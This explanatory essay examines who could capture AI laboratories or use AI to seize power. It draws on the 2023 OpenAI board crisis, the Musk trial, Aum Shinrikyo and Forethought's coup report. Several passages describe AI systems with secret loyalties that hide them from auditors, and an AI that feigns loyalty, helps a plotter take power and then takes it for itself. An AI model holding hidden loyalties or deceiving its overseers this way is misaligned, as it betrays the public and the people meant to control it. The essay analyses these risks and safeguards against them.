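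| Computing suppliers | provide or withhold chips and data centres | they want the company's business |
| Governments | pass laws, cancel contracts, use force | courts, legislatures and a shortage of experts |

In a serious dispute, the outcome depends on which of these groups can manage without the others.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. In 2019 it created a company that could accept investors' money, but left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors had a duty to pursue the mission of making AI benefit humanity, even at the investors' expense.

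On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave almost no details.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. It offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, himself a director, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned on 22 November, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

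The employees had several reasons to sign. Many trusted Altman or feared that the company would fall apart. They were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Business Insider later reported that few wanted to work for Microsoft. As in Granovetter's model, each signature made the next easier, because staying behind in an empty company looked worse as the list grew.

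Nobody could legally force the directors to resign, but if they had stayed, they would have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

### Why the directors acted

Much of the evidence comes from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In video testimony quoted by Fortune (2026), Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief in 2023, testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

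Altman blamed misunderstandings and denied that he had tried to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). Sutskever, who had first taken his concerns to Toner, later said he regretted his part in the affair (Click2Houston, 2026).

Another explanation is that the directors thought OpenAI was selling products too fast to be safe. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not worries about product safety. The new board published only a summary of the review, and had an interest in ending the dispute. The explanations overlap, since directors who fear a technology have more reason to mind when its developer withholds information.

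Distrust of Altman is the best supported motive, because people on different sides described it, including Murati, who had signed the letter demanding his return. Her signature also suggests that the staff's support for him was less like devotion to a leader than one might assume from the number who signed.

### Control of OpenAI since then

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It owns 22.5 percent of the shares, Microsoft owns 23.3 percent, and employees and other investors own the rest. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, as ABC7 News reported, so the foundation is a less independent check than its legal powers suggest.

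Investors have also become harder to defy. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that OpenAI played depositions from McCauley and Murati at the trial to show that its leaders had thought massive outside investment necessary. Another witness, whom The Mendocino Voice (2026) names as Campbell, agreed that commercial products needed huge computing power but said the mission did not necessarily need it. She may be right, but a laboratory that gave up commercial products would probably fall behind.

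Musk's lawsuit tried to change who ran OpenAI by asking, among other things, for Altman's removal from the board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman testified that Musk had once sought a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted his control to pass to his children, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. In May 2026 the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

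### Claims that believers have captured the laboratories

Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put much of its money and talent into reducing AI risks. Days after the dismissal, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in an article for The Information. But Khosla had money at stake, and neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo was prominent in the movement.

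In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue more broadly that the race to build human-level AI grew out of a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. Torres has elsewhere treated effective accelerationism, a loose movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible, as a variant of the same beliefs. People who held such ideas did start several laboratories, but profit and rivalry between companies also explain why the race continues. A theory that covers both those who want to slow AI down and those who want to speed it up can't predict much about what a laboratory will do.

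Neither claim, even if true, would show that fanatics run a laboratory, because fanaticism requires hatred and a readiness for violence as well as conviction. Toner reportedly told executives that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission, which suggests strong conviction. But the directors acted through a vote, negotiated with their opponents and gave way after five days.

### Founding a laboratory and hiring its staff

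A committed group can found its own laboratory, as people with strong convictions about AI have done more than once. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety started Anthropic. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who both supported effective altruism. Anthropic created a trust whose members own no shares but can choose a majority of the company's directors.

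Founders have trouble keeping such a group together as it grows. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026. Even if everyone who worked there in November 2023 had stayed, they would have made up only 17 percent of the staff. The Bolsheviks' underground veterans had likewise become a small minority of their party by October 1917.

Success also makes it harder to screen recruits for commitment. Sutskever testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, ABC7 News reports. That sacrifice signaled commitment at the time, but by 2026 he valued his stake in the company at about $7 billion. Someone who joins a leading laboratory today gives up little and may become rich, so the club model predicts many recruits who care mainly about the money. Strict demands could keep them out, but the laboratory would also lose researchers to competitors.

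A fanatical group would have a harder time starting an AI laboratory than Anthropic's founders did, because it would have to hide its aims from investors and from hundreds of colleagues who could report it to the police or the press. It might do better to place a few members in an existing laboratory.

### Winning the board or the management

OpenAI's directors had a majority on the board but little support among the staff or investors. The communists Selznick described had a similar problem when they captured a union's offices and then lost its members to rival unions. A faction trying to control a laboratory through its board would need a replacement chief executive the staff would accept, enough money to do without hostile investors, and another supplier of computing power.

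The chief executive is in a stronger position than a director. He chooses the senior managers, controls what information reaches the board and can claim credit for the value of everyone's shares. A faction could therefore gain more from one trusted chief executive than from several directors. But it would still depend on him staying loyal, and he would need its help least once he was in office.

### Taking over the state

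Governments can override an AI company's owners. They can ban its products, restrict chip sales or take over the company in an emergency. Governments that are customers can also pressure the company through their contracts. In 2026 the US military ended its contract with Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use the company's AI. Anthropic was able to refuse the military's terms, but a government that controlled the courts might not have accepted the refusal.

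Taking over a state is probably the most promising route for a fanatical movement, because such movements have done it before but have never taken over a leading technology company. Hitler and Mussolini gained working states, with their industries and scientists. A similar movement that won power in the United States or China would have the most advanced AI projects within its reach, without first having to persuade their staff of anything.

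But the movement has to take a country with a leading AI project. Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan together have about 2 percent of the world's people and roughly half a percent of its economic output, and none has such a project. Committed minorities have done best in collapsing states, which are the least likely to have one.

### Stealing a model

A trained AI model is a set of files, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers. An ideological group might have an advantage in stealing a model, because a believer inside a laboratory would not need a bribe and would be less likely to betray the group.

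A laboratory whose model was stolen would still have the original, its staff and its computing power, and would soon have a better model. The thieves would need many expensive chips to run a large model at scale. Theft is therefore more useful to a group that wants to do damage, or to a government that already has data centres, than to a small movement that wants to rule.

### Building one independently: Aum Shinrikyo

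Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect led by Shoko Asahara, is a good test of what devotion can achieve without a state. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, more than a thousand of whom had given up their families and property to live in its communes. It also had hundreds of millions of dollars and several trained scientists. In 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all of them lost. The sect then turned to weapons for mass murder.

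The sect sprayed what it believed to be botulinum toxin from trucks in 1990, and anthrax bacteria from one of its Tokyo buildings in 1993. Nobody died from either. The anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. They found that Asahara's absolute authority made it easy to start and pay for the weapons programmes but distorted both the work and the assessment of its results. Asahara trusted Seiichi Endo, the head of the biological work, who had studied virology but had too little relevant experience. The sect could not easily bring in better scientists without exposing its plans.

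Aum's chemical programme had a more capable leader. The group killed eight people with the nerve gas sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The Japanese government was never in danger of falling. Police raided Aum's buildings two days after the subway attack and arrested its leaders over the following months.

A sect that tried to build leading AI would face a bigger obstacle than Aum did. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, not counting running costs and salaries. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city would also be harder to hide than the chemical plant Aum hid in a village. A sect could download a free model instead, but its opponents could use the same one.

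Endo's failure is less reassuring about weapons, because a capable AI model might provide the expertise he lacked. A future group like Aum could then kill far more people while remaining just as unable to govern.

### Rulers who no longer need followers

The Forethought report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse orders, stall or talk to journalists. The Shah lost control of Iran partly because oil workers stopped work, and the Russian Provisional Government fell because its garrison would not defend it. If machines could do these people's jobs, a ruler might no longer need anyone's consent.

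In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* to explain ordinary military coups. Soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. They occupy the radio station, announce that the army supports them and rely on nobody contradicting them. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army can be enough if the rest are unsure of one another. By the same logic, 10 percent of a country's military robots could carry out a coup if the other 90 percent did nothing in a crisis.

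Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could make coups easier:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A president or general might insist that military and government AI follow his orders, with weak legal limits or none.
- **Secret loyalty.** An AI system might appear to serve an institution while serving a particular person or group. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest risk here, because they could influence systems that the government later buys.
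- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might have far better AI than anyone else for planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

The three could also reinforce each other. For example, someone with exclusive access to the best AI could more easily hide a secret loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

### Safeguards and their limits

Forethought wants AI companies to train their systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. It also wants independent auditors to check the systems for secret loyalties, and security rules that apply even to the chief executive. Governments should buy military AI from several developers and ensure that no one person can command enough of it to seize power. Forethought advises against merging the leading projects into one unless that is necessary to reduce other dangers.

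A rule that AI must obey the law would have done little to stop Hitler in 1933. The Reichstag Fire Decree and the Enabling Act were lawful in form, and AI that followed the law would have enforced them at least as readily as the Prussian police did. Forethought accepts that a constitutional crisis, in which authorities disagree about what is legal, is a hard case for such a rule. Splitting command of the AI among several people looks more reliable because it does not depend on how the AI interprets the law.

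Guarding against insiders also conflicts with guarding against sects. Giving more people access to powerful AI makes it harder for one executive to dominate others, but easier for a future sect like Aum to obtain it. Forethought proposes a compromise in which the most dangerous abilities are shared only with auditors, several parts of government and other trusted bodies. This should work as long as those bodies remain independent of each other.

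### Does this help fanatics or insiders?

Fanatical movements have loyal followers, which most ambitious executives lack. AI that supplies loyalty should therefore help the executives more. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 people in key posts, and each decides independently. The table shows the chance that all 20 obey.

| | 20 people | 5 people and 15 obedient machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary officials, each 80% likely to obey | 1% | 33% |
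| Committed followers, each 99% likely to obey | 82% | 95% |

The machines make the executive's coup about 28 times as likely to succeed, but add little to the fanatic's chances. The exact figures mean little, because in practice people watch what others do before deciding. The fanatic in the example also already has 20 followers in the right posts. Getting them there is usually the hard part, while an insider has the posts from the start.

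AI might help fanatics more after they take power. Trotsky had to employ tsarist officers, and Khomeini began with a cabinet of liberal professionals, because their own followers could not do the work. A movement with capable AI could do without such people from the first day. Davidson points out that leaders now need a justification that a broad coalition of supporters can accept. A ruler who could govern without a coalition would have less reason to moderate the way Hayat Tahrir al-Sham did in Syria.

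The safeguards would probably also deter executives more than fanatics. Forethought hopes that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance arose. That is plausible of executives, but a fanatic who believes that everything depends on victory would be more likely to try even when the odds were poor. The two groups can also overlap, since a company's leader could become a fanatic, or a fanatic could rise to lead a company.

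### Objections from 2026

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a concentration of power is not by itself permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment also has to explain why courts, rivals and other means of correction would fail. Forethought offers reasons, such as AI workers that make strikes useless, but they apply only once machines can do nearly everything.

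Militaries may not automate that far, or that soon. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that AI agents built on language models are unsuitable for some decisions about killing, because they take over interpretation and initiative that people should keep. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses whether automated weapons can leave room for the kind of disobedience human soldiers are capable of, and suggests that countries should insist on human control of their adversaries' weapons. But it also predicts that an arms race will push commanders towards replacing people, and they may do so despite good arguments against it if a rival is automating faster.

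Secret loyalties may also be difficult to create. *AI Integrity* (2026) ranks sophisticated ones among the hardest attacks, which require access inside the company. That requirement rules out most sects but not the executives Forethought worries about, and *AI Integrity* predicts that they would be most tempted during a sudden jump in capabilities.

A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Forethought notes that a system might pretend to be loyal, help someone seize power and then take it for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a leader facing a deadline and a rival could wrongly feel sure of controlling the AI, as Papen did with Hitler.

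### How far staff still matter

A walkout threat like the one OpenAI's employees made in 2023 would have less force against a company whose AI could do the employees' work. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is only a rough guide.

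Even if it is accurate, people were still leading about three quarters of the research in August 2026, and a mass resignation would have done great damage. But the change took only six months, and if it continues, employees will have much less power over their employers within a few years. Any rules that depend on their refusal will weaken too.

Some employees have tried to use their influence while they have it. In July 2026, people working at AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the speed of development. An open letter is weaker than the threat to quit that OpenAI's staff made in 2023, when nearly all of them backed a single demand and had another job waiting. Employees who want the whole industry to slow down have no such job offer, and each of them can expect a competitor to carry on with the work.

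Staff power also does not guarantee safety. In 2023 the employees used it to defeat the only body with a legal duty to put the mission ahead of profit. They might defend a chief executive who really was planning to seize power in the same way, if they liked him and did not know his plans.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement on AI safety, which the Associated Press (September 2026) described as a promise to "self-police". The agreement is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company is to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the rest.

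Two of these checks could make a secret loyalty harder to hide. An outside auditor might notice signs of one, and a board committee that heard from the auditor directly would depend less on what the chief executive chose to tell it. OpenAI's directors lacked that kind of information in 2023. But the companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets no common testing method. The agreement focuses on models that help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or that break into computer systems unexpectedly, rather than on executives who give improper orders to an obedient model.

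The companies had made little visible progress by early December. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire auditors and form their internal teams by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, which is also the deadline for minimum internal standards.

The accord does even less to prevent the government itself from misusing AI. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new federal force that coordinates policy on advanced AI. Forethought recommended that the courts and legislators from all major parties share in overseeing advanced AI, because a head of state is among those most able to misuse it. Under the accord, the companies answer to their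 own boards and deal with officials who work for the president.
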